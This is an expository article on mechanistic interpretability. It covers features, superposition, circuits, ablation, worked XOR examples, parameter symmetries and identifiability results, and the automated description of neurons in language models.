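# What interpretability methods can establish about features and circuits in neural networks

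## Neurons, features, circuits and the three things an explanation can be about

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on example data. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data but not the weights themselves, and training leaves no record of what any particular weight is for. Researchers therefore take the finished network apart, propose what the parts do, and test the proposals by experiment. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, but most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

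Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can read every number inside a network exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment perfectly, and still not understand the network. Researchers have not settled what would count as understanding it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

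### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2, and bias b outputs ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b). A neuron's output on a given input is called its activation.

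An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a set of such neurons side by side. It maps a vector h to W2·ReLU(W1·h + b1) + b2. Each row of the matrix W1 holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of W2 holds what that neuron adds to the output when it is active.

Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, so the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this additive form central to mechanistic work because it lets a researcher split a result into contributions from individual components. The split is slightly idealised, since real transformers also rescale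 the stream between layers. It also captures only a component's direct contribution, and not the effects the component has by changing what later components read.

An MLP layer processes each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vector of every position it can attend to. It converts the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one, uses them to average those positions' value vectors, and writes a transformed version of the result into the stream.

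### Features and superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features as the unit to explain. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in activation space, the space of all vectors that a layer can produce.

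The word "feature" has caused confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Which contents a network represents and which vehicles carry them are separate research questions.

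If features are directions, a layer's activation vector h is approximately a sum α1·φ1 + α2·φ2 + …, where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. Projecting h onto a feature's φ measures its strength, at least roughly. Barez and colleagues regard this linear model as an approximation that works in some settings, and list counterexamples to it.

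Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. For example, a two-neuron layer can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. The projection of any direction onto another is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two spurious values to zero. When the first two are both active at strength 1, their projections are 0.5 each instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if few features are active at once. It also makes neurons polysemantic, since three directions cannot all align with two axes.

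Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes is responsible for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, formally define a circuit as any part of the network's computational graph that contains at least one path from input to output. The entire network meets this definition, so identifying a circuit is informative only because of the claim that it is responsible for the behaviour. Researchers test that claim by intervening on the network.

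Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on some other input. Patching copies an activation from the model's run on a chosen input into its run on another. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes copying an activation from a language model's run on "the capital of Italy is" into its run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component matters for the difference between the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about the processing the prompts share, such as where the model determines that the answer should be a city.

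### What a functional description states

A functional description of a component states what drives it, what it computes and what its output changes. Sharkey and colleagues accept descriptions that cover either the causes of an activation or its consequences, and prefer those that cover both. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) makes the same division in terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is how it transforms its inputs, and its projective field is how it influences later processing. Most interpretability methods analyze activations, which reflect only the receptive field. This is a limitation because two neurons could respond to exactly the same inputs and push the output in opposite directions.

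"Function" has two senses here. In mathematics, a function assigns an output to every input, and a neuron's weights and bias specify its function in this sense exactly. In a functional description, "function" means a role within a larger system.

The standard philosophical account of roles comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). Cummins argued that stating a part's function explains how the system containing it is able to do what it does, whereas many philosophers had assumed that it explains why the part is there. For example, an assembly line can build a product because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks are done in an organised sequence. A worker's function is whichever of their many abilities we use to explain how the line builds the product. In general, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if the part can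 do F and the analysis adequately explains G partly by citing that ability.

An obvious objection is that this account counts too many things as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives two stock examples: a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve, and the thumping noise of the heart. Cummins accepted part of this objection. On his account, the heart is a pump relative to circulation and a noise-maker relative to the body's capacity to make sounds. But he held that an analysis is worth giving only to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. Some critics find that restriction vague.

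Because a neuron's role is relative to a capacity, the claim "this neuron detects negation" is incomplete until someone names the capacity that the detection serves. A polysemantic neuron can therefore have one role in parsing French and another in writing code without contradiction. Even a well-established role does not explain why training produced the neuron. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that interpretability research has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and has left open how and why those mechanisms form.

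### Two networks that compute XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The course text *The XOR Problem* describes it as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron, a network with no hidden neurons, cannot compute. Two hidden neurons are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

Network A: y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

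Network B: y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Input (x1, x2) | A's two neurons | A's output | B's two neurons | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same outputs on all four binary inputs but compute them differently. A's first neuron counts how many inputs are on. Its second neuron is active only when both are on, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count. In B, one neuron is active when x1 exceeds x2, the other when x2 exceeds x1, and the output adds them. A's hidden neurons are in the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they carry no information about which input was on. B's hidden neurons distinguish those two cases, but not (0, 0) from (1, 1).

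Ablation distinguishes the two networks without any new inputs. Setting each network's second neuron to zero makes A wrong only on (1, 1), where it returns 2, and B wrong only on (0, 1), where it returns 0.

The last row of the table shows that A and B are also different mathematical functions. A depends only on the sum of its inputs and B only on their difference. Inside the square whose corners are the four binary inputs, A's output exceeds B's by twice the distance to the nearest side, reaching a gap of 1 at the centre. Their outputs are equal along the sides, so no number of tests there would distinguish them. Matching behaviour on the data therefore doesn't determine either the function or the mechanism. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether the network will ever receive an input from inside the square.

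### Weights, computation and behaviour

An explanation of either network can be about its behaviour, about its computation on some input, or about its weights.

Behaviour means the outputs on a stated set of inputs. "It returns 1 exactly when the inputs differ" fully describes the behaviour of both A and B on the four binary inputs.

An explanation of the computation on one input describes how activations pass through the network. On (1, 0), A's first neuron has activation 1, its second has activation 0, and the output is 1. This explanation is complete without the second neuron, so the first neuron alone is a sufficient circuit for A on (1, 0), though not for XOR on all four inputs. Barez and colleagues draw the same distinction between studies that look for the components behind a capability, tested over a whole dataset, and studies that trace the features behind one output.

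An explanation of the weights has to account for all of them, including the −2 in network A, which makes no difference on three of the four binary inputs. It also has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. The weights determine the computation on every input, and therefore the behaviour, but a list of them explains neither. Without further assumptions, we cannot infer the computation from the behaviour, or the weights from either.

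Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the network itself, not the surrounding software with its prompts and tools. Ontic explanations refer to things really present in the network, not to convenient fictions. Causal-mechanistic explanations trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. The definition rules out "returns 1 when the inputs differ" as a mechanistic explanation of A, which seems right. Much published work also falls short of it, because a circuit often captures only part of the computation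 behind a behaviour.

Williams and colleagues argue that the usual contrast between "mechanistic" and "behavioural" research is misleading, because finding a mechanism depends on studying behaviour. Researchers have to establish what the network does before they can ask how it does it. Well-chosen behavioural tests (edge cases, patterns of breakdown, errors typical of one algorithm) then narrow down the possible mechanisms. Testing the input (0.5, 0.5), for example, rules out one of two candidate mechanisms without anyone looking inside the network. Even ablation and patching usually work by observing a change in output.

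### Three questions about uniqueness

Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them uniquely. Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. Both uses depend on the stated evidence and criteria, and both may allow for specified harmless changes, such as listing the same neurons in a different order. The term covers three separate questions about neural networks, and answering one does not answer the others.

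The function does not in general determine the weights, because some changes to the weights, called parameter symmetries, leave the function unchanged. One example is swapping A's two neurons along with their connections.

Whether behaviour on limited data determines the function depends on what else we can justifiably assume. Four points are not enough in general, as A and B show. If the function had to be linear plus a constant, any three points not on one line would determine it. Networks with hidden neurons are far more flexible, so the same data can fit functions that differ elsewhere.

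Even when a network's weights and function are known, more than one explanation can fit it. One account of A is that the first neuron counts the active inputs and the second subtracts two when both are on. Another treats the first neuron as an OR gate, on whenever its activation is above zero, and the second as an AND gate, so that A returns 1 when OR is on and AND is off. Both accounts fit all four binary inputs, but patching can distinguish them. Suppose we run A on (1, 1) but give the first neuron the activation it has on (1, 0), which is 1 instead of 2. The OR gate is still on, so the gate account predicts an unchanged output of 0. The counting account predicts 1 − 2 = −1, and the network does return −1. Yet a researcher who scores any output below 0.5 as "off" would record no difference, and both accounts would still fit. Whether the explanation is unique therefore depends on the criterion,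 and Méloux and colleagues found conflicting accounts that passed the field's own tests perfectly in small trained networks.

Researchers disagree about whether a network's behaviour has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi posit an idealised explanation of that behaviour in terms of the network's learned internal structure, the "ur-explanation", and argue that it is unique. Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume a single true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the real one, and on this view a decomposition of a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. The two positions partly agree, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation for a human reader depends on that reader's concepts and aims. They defend the uniqueness of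 the ur-explanation itself, which several different descriptions could reasonably approximate.

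## Why a network's function does not fix its weights, and what stays the same

Because of parameter symmetries, even a network's output on every possible input does not determine its weights. Network A, the XOR network that counts its active inputs, shows the main symmetries.

### Rewriting network A

With s = x1 + x2, network A computes ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1). A neuron's readout is the number that multiplies its activation in the output, such as −2 for the second neuron. Each row of the table gives a different set of weights for the same function.

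| Change | Resulting network | Activations on (1, 0) | Activations on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Swap the two neurons | −2·ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s) | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Double neuron 2's incoming weights and bias, halve its readout | ReLU(s) − ReLU(2s − 2) | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Split neuron 1 into two copies | ½·ReLU(s) + ½·ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
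| Add a cancelling pair | ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |

Swapping the neurons only renumbers them. Doubling neuron 2's pre-activation and halving its readout leaves the output unchanged because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). On input (1, 1), its activation rises from 1 to 2 while its readout goes from −2 to −1, so it still subtracts 2. The two copies of neuron 1 can have any readouts that add up to 1, such as ½ and ½ or 3 and −2.

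Ablation results can differ between networks that compute the same function. Setting neuron 1 to zero in the original network lowers the output on (1, 0) from 1 to 0. If neuron 1 is replaced by two copies that split its readout equally, ablating one copy lowers the output only to 0.5. If the copies instead have readouts 3 and −2, the output is −2 after ablating the first and 3 after ablating the second.

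The cancelling pair is the most misleading case. On (1, 0) both of its neurons have activation 1, and they add +1 and −1 to the output. Setting the activation of the neuron with readout +1 to zero lowers the output from the correct 1 to 0. The other three inputs are unaffected, because x1 − x2 is not positive on any of them. Replacing the activation with its average over the four inputs (0.25) instead gives an output of 0.25 on (1, 0), which is still far from correct. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that this neuron is necessary for XOR on (1, 0). That is true in this network, but the neuron does not help compute XOR, and removing both members of the pair changes no output. Readouts of +100 and −100 would make the ablation effect a hundred times larger without changing the network's function.

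Adding the pair also makes the hidden activations encode which input was on, although the output never depends on that information.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

The oldest results concern tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and readout together leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992), Héctor Sussmann proved that for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, these sign flips and reordering the neurons are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. A two-neuron network of this kind has 2² × 2! = 8 equivalent sets of weights, all containing the same two neurons up to order and sign.

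*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) extends the question to networks of any depth and to other nonlinear functions. It starts from relations in which a weighted sum of stretched and shifted copies of the nonlinear function is constant. For tanh, the relation is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0. The left side is a small network that outputs zero on every input, and such "zero networks" are templates for rewriting larger ones. Some nonlinear functions allow much more rewriting than tanh. The clipped ReLU, c(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies c(t) = ½·c(2t) + ½·c(2t − 1), so one neuron can be split into two, then three, and so on without limit.

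Vlačić and Bölcskei proved that these relations generate every network with a given function, unless some network outputs zero everywhere without containing any such relation. They showed that no such exception exists for tanh and a class of similar activation functions, which settled a problem posed by Fefferman. The theorem assumes that we know the function on its whole domain. If we know it only on a finite sample, more networks are possible, as networks A and B illustrate.

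ReLU networks are harder to analyse. Each ReLU neuron can be rescaled by any positive factor, so it has infinitely many equivalent settings and not just two. ReLU also satisfies ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, whose right side is a sloping line instead of a constant, and Vlačić and Bölcskei leave relations of that type out of their theory. This relation permits changes that go well beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, the following two networks agree on every input:

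ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2)

ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)

Neither network contains a redundant neuron, yet one has a neuron that is active when x1 is positive, and the other has a neuron that is active when x1 is negative. Depth adds further freedom because ReLU neurons that are active on every input they receive behave like a linear layer, whose outputs can be mixed together as long as the next layer undoes the mixing.

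### The part of a ReLU network that symmetries cannot change

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how the known symmetries affect the hidden activations of a network with one hidden layer. They use "feature" to mean the list of activations that one neuron produces across a set of inputs. Every symmetry in their catalogue reduces to adding, duplicating or scaling features, or reversing one of these steps. For example, doubling neuron 2 scales a feature, splitting neuron 1 duplicates one, and the cancelling pair adds a feature and then duplicates it.

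Each ReLU neuron switches on along a line in input space (a hyperplane when there are more than two inputs). For each such line, a quantity β stays fixed across all networks that compute the same function. Each neuron on the line contributes the length of its incoming weight vector, with the bias counted as an extra entry, multiplied by its readout weight. β is the sum of these products over all neurons that share the line, including any that face opposite ways across it.

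In network A, neuron 1 has the incoming vector (1, 1, 0), of length √2, and readout 1, so its β is √2 ≈ 1.41. Neuron 2 has the incoming vector (1, 1, −1), of length √3, and readout −2, so its β is −2√3 ≈ −3.46. Doubling neuron 2's incoming vector and halving its readout gives 2√3 × (−1), so β is unchanged. Splitting neuron 1 gives two neurons that each contribute √2/2, and these add up to the original √2. For the cancelling pair, β is √2 − √2 = 0.

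Since ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, each neuron contributes a bend, which β records, and a straight part. The sum of the straight parts is also fixed. In network A, it is 1 − ½(x1 + x2). Theiss and colleagues proved that their symmetries connect two ReLU networks exactly when all the β values and this sum match. In network B, both neurons share the line x1 = x2, their combined β is 2√2, and the sum is zero, so no sequence of these symmetries turns A into B. It makes sense that β is fixed, because it measures how sharply the function bends along a line.

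A line with nonzero β is essential, and every equivalent network must have at least one neuron on it. Neurons on lines where β is zero are removable. Neuroscientists compare networks with brains using representational geometry, the table of inner products between the hidden activation vectors of every pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues use the distinction between essential and other lines to split this table into an essential part, which comes from neurons on essential lines, and an auxiliary part, which comes from all the other neurons.

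The auxiliary part can account for most of the network's squared activation. If the incoming weights of A's cancelling pair are multiplied by 10 and its readouts are divided by 10, each member of the pair has activation 10 on (1, 0), but the pair still contributes nothing to the output. All squared activations over the four inputs then sum to 207, of which the pair supplies 200, or 97%.

Theiss and colleagues asked how strongly a network's geometry could be made to correlate with an arbitrary reference table without changing the network's function. The range of possible correlations widens as neurons are added, toward limits that do not depend on the function. If the inputs are affinely independent, as they usually are when their number is at most the input dimension plus one, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to +1 or to −1 for any reference. With P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons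 beyond the minimum are enough, which is 4,949 for 100 images. A high correlation between a network's geometry and brain recordings is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the two compute the same thing.

Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, of which 296 converged and formed six clusters. Apart from differences in input coding, overall scale and an output constant, 34 of the networks had the form of network A and 83 had the form of network B. The networks in some clusters depend only on the sum of the inputs, and those in the others depend only on their difference. The geometries of these two families were nearly uncorrelated. But when the researchers took a neuron from one family, added it to a network from the other with a readout of zero, then duplicated and rescaled it, the network kept the same function while its geometry moved towards that of the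 first family.

### Restoring uniqueness by choosing the smallest weights

Theiss and colleagues remove this freedom by choosing, among all equivalent networks, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, biases and readouts. For a single neuron, the symmetry fixes the product of incoming length and readout, and the sum of their squares is smallest when the two are equal in size. Network A's total is 10. Rebalancing its two neurons lowers this to 2 × (1.41 + 3.46) ≈ 9.76, the lowest total of any equivalent network. A cancelling pair adds to the total but contributes nothing to the function, so the chosen network has none. Each essential line then affects the geometry in proportion to the size of its β.

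The result requires that the network can reproduce the straight remainder without any neuron's contribution opposing its line's β, and that the products of each line's β and its unit incoming vector are linearly independent. Network A and all six types of trained solution meet both conditions, so each has a single minimum-norm geometry at every width from two neurons up.

Training may not reach the minimum of the squared incoming weights, even with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that pushes towards it. The unique answer depends on which rule we choose as well as on the function. If we minimise squared activations instead, the geometry depends on which inputs we measured. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue covers every pair of networks with the same function, and they leave out symmetries that act across several layers.

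### Symmetries in transformers

Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so the query and key matrices affect them only through their product. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix M and every key by the inverse transpose of M, the scores stay the same, but the angles between queries can change. For example, M = [1 1; 0 1] turns the perpendicular queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete description of such symmetries for standard transformers. It covers models with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys according to their position and so allows fewer choices of M.

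These symmetries affect gradients, which measure how sensitive the error is to each weight and which researchers often use to judge which heads matter. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied heads' query weights by a constant and divided their key weights by the same constant. This changed the gradient rankings but not the predictions. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In one sentiment classifier, Kim pruned 22 heads according to each ranking, and the two sets differed by four heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. Eight public models that Kim checked were already slightly unbalanced in this way, and some standard compression methods rescale weights before any pruning step. Kim proposes balancing the paired matrices before measuring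 gradients, which made the two versions of each model agree in every test.

How freely we can change the weights without changing the function depends on the part of the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, because of the query–key symmetry, the function does not determine the angles between query vectors, but this symmetry has no effect on the residual stream. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) states more generally that if the next layer applies a linear map to a hidden vector, we can make any invertible change of coordinates to that vector and undo it in the next layer's weights.

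MLP layers are more constrained because each neuron passes through its nonlinear function separately, so mixing two neurons before that step generally changes the result. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that neurons in the gated MLP layers common in current language models can be reordered but not freely rotated into one another. There is therefore more reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units than individual entries of a query vector.

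Gated neurons have a sign symmetry. In the widely used SwiGLU design, a neuron has three weight vectors, called gate, up and down. Its activation is Swish(gate·x) × (up·x), where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and it adds the activation times the down vector to the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) notes that flipping the signs of both the up and down vectors preserves the neuron's input-output behaviour. If the gate factor is 2 and up·x is 3, the activation is 6 and the neuron adds 6 × down. After the flip, the activation is −6 and the neuron adds −6 × (−down), which is the same vector.

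The sign of a gated neuron's activation on a given input is therefore a convention. A difference in sign between two inputs is still meaningful, because the neuron adds its output vector for one and subtracts it for the other. A researcher who described such a neuron only from its largest positive activations would be describing a completely different set of inputs after the sign flip.

### Do these symmetries make neurons uninterpretable?

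There can be a fact about what a neuron does even though the network's function alone does not determine its weights. The uniqueness theorems are about whether someone who knows only the function could recover the weights, whereas an interpretability researcher already has them. In network A, neuron 2 cancels the count when both inputs are on. This is true even though network B computes the same function with different weights, just as we can read one sorting program even though others exist.

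The theorems do limit how far such a finding extends. It is false that all networks that compute XOR contain a neuron that cancels a count, because B has no such neuron. Some statements about A are also partly a matter of convention. The statement that neuron 2 has activation 1 on (1, 1) depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, but the statement that neuron 2 subtracts 2 from the output on (1, 1) does not.

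Yao and colleagues propose, as a general rule, that if rewriting a network without changing its function changes some quantity, that quantity belongs to the parameterisation and not to the model. This is right for claims about the function but seems too strict for claims about the computation. Although a symmetry can remove the cancelling pair, in a network that contains it the pair makes the hidden layer record which input was on. A researcher could report this as a fact about that network's computation, provided they do not present it as part of how the network solves XOR.

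The better case for scepticism is that many interpretability methods take only activations as input, and activations do not distinguish essential from auxiliary structure. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could tell from the enlarged network A's activations which input was on. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* against the common inference that if a probe can decode something, the model uses it. Methods that look for the largest patterns in the activations would do even worse, because the rescaled pair supplies 97% of the total squared activation. As the ablation example showed, intervening on one neuron at a time does not solve the problem either.

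In network A, we can easily detect the cancellation by adding up the readouts of neurons with matching incoming weights, rather than looking only at activations. In a large model, cancellation could be approximate and spread over many neurons and layers, and β covers only a single hidden layer. We also do not know how much auxiliary structure ordinary training produces. Theiss and colleagues built their enlarged networks by hand, and weight decay discourages neurons that do nothing useful. This objection is a good reason to check how activations affect later layers, but it does not show that most of what activation-based methods find is auxiliary.

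### What recurs when a network is trained again

Symmetries also affect whether a finding about one network applies to another trained the same way. In an ordinary layer, all neurons are interchangeable before training, so the random starting weights determine which neuron takes which role. If neuron 17 detects negation in one run, we have no reason to expect it to do so in the next.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies when the same features land on the same neurons across runs, a property it calls neuron identifiability. One way to encourage this is to break the symmetry between neurons, for example by fixing a different random selection of each neuron's weights and training only the rest. The paper shows that this can fail because of the data. Suppose a neuron cannot take input from one pixel of an image, but a neighbouring pixel always has the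 same value. The neuron can use the neighbouring pixel instead, so it remains interchangeable with the others on the images it actually receives.

Even when every neuron can compute every feature, some may need larger weights to do it. For example, a neuron blocked from one pixel can read a neighbouring pixel instead, but if that pixel is always a tenth as bright, the neuron needs a weight ten times as large. Bürgin and colleagues measure the smallest weight norm with which a given neuron can compute a given function on the data. Since training tends to favour small weights, neurons are more likely to take the same roles across runs when reassigning features would require much larger weights. Their analysis assumes that separate runs learn roughly the same set of features.

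The guarantee is stronger for whole representations than for neurons. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) considered models that compute a vector f(x) from the input and a vector g(y) for each possible output, and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form, with f(x) as the representation just before the final output step. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models give identical probabilities, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map.

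The proof uses the fact that, for any two outputs a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x), which must be the same in both models. Each pair of outputs therefore gives one linear equation relating the two versions of f(x). If f(x) has M entries, then M pairs whose differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent give enough equations to solve for one version in terms of the other. A classifier therefore needs at least M + 1 classes. In experiments with finite data, the representations came closer to a linear match as the amount of data, network size and amount of training increased.

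Any property that can be read linearly from one model's final representation can therefore also be read linearly from the other's. But an invertible linear map can change angles, lengths and the meaning of individual coordinates, so the theorem does not single out particular neurons or directions as features. It applies only to the final representation and requires the two models' probabilities to agree exactly.

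### Should explanations be invariant?

Yao and colleagues' rule suggests a practical test: rewrite a network using a known symmetry, run the interpretability method again, and see whether the conclusion survives. Kim did this for gradient rankings, and many of them failed. A more ambitious proposal comes from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, who want to define interpretability itself by four symmetries. These are not changes to weights. They relate a model to the person trying to understand it:

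- The person can predict the model's outputs (inference equivariance).
- The model keeps only the input information that the task needs (information invariance).
- The model's concepts mean the same as the person's (concept-closure invariance).
- The model belongs to a class of functions that the person can reason about (structural invariance).

Their example of the last condition is XOR. A student who can think only in terms of weighted sums cannot predict an XOR model, so the model is not interpretable to the student. It is interpretable to a researcher who can predict it by also using the term max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which network A's second neuron computes.

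Joshi and colleagues agree that invariance matters, but object that Barbiero and colleagues do not explain how violating one of their symmetries would make an existing method fail. They also object that the definition favours structure that matches human concepts. This risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but has no familiar name. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that four symmetries may not be enough and say that others can be added. This does not answer the streetlight objection, because three of the four conditions are defined relative to a human user. A network could fail all three even if its weights and activations fully revealed its mechanism. The definition is better suited to designing models that people can follow than to judging whether an account of an existing network is correct.

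## Describing what a single neuron does

Parameter symmetries do not generally mix the neurons of an MLP layer, so an obvious way to explain a network is to describe its neurons one by one. Much of the field gave up on this around 2023 because too many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Since late 2025, several groups have returned to it with better tools and much more encouraging results.

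### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Most current language models use gated neurons, each of which adds this vector to the residual stream:

Swish(gate·x) × (up·x) × down

Here x is the vector that the MLP layer takes as input, and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). The first two factors give the activation, which changes from token to token. The down vector is the same on every input, so the neuron can only add or subtract multiples of that vector.

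A full description of such a neuron has two halves. The input half covers which text makes the activation strongly positive or negative, and the output half covers how adding the down vector affects later layers and the predicted token. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) notes that studies of the input half are probably the most common and that studies relating the two halves are rarer.

Their tool shows why the halves need to be studied together. They ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded each neuron's strongest activations separately for each combination of signs of gate·x and up·x. One neuron in the final layer has a down vector that closely matches the direction for predicting the word "again". The table gives their findings for this neuron, along with the activation that the formula gives when the two products have sizes 2 and 3.

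| gate·x | up·x | Activation | Text on which the "again" neuron has this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | No obvious pattern |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one, as after "once" |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | No obvious pattern |

The neuron's gate and up vectors are very similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and up products to usually have the same sign, but 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate product and a negative up product. They saw no obvious connection between those cases and "again". The neuron may subtract the "again" direction where a different adverb belongs, but confirming this would require an ablation.

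The readable cases, where both products are negative, make up 17.3% of the activations. These activations are weak because Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a tool that listed only the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would miss the one role that matches its output vector.

### Automated description and its tests

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so researchers use other language models to describe them. They run the model they are studying on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate a neuron most. They show these passages to a second model, which writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Then they test the description on other text.

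Researchers test a neuron's description in three main ways. In detection, a judge model uses the description to predict whether the neuron fires on a new passage. In simulation, a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. In input synthesis, a model uses the description to write new text that should activate the neuron strongly.

The tests reveal different errors. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado. The description "mountain states in the US" is too broad, but it would score well on detection if the other passages were random, because few random passages mention Utah or Wyoming. Input synthesis would reveal the error when a passage about Utah failed to activate the neuron. The description "Colorado ski resorts" is too narrow, but it would score well on input synthesis, because text about Colorado ski resorts does activate the neuron. Detection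 would reveal the error if the test included a passage about Denver's city council, which activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description.

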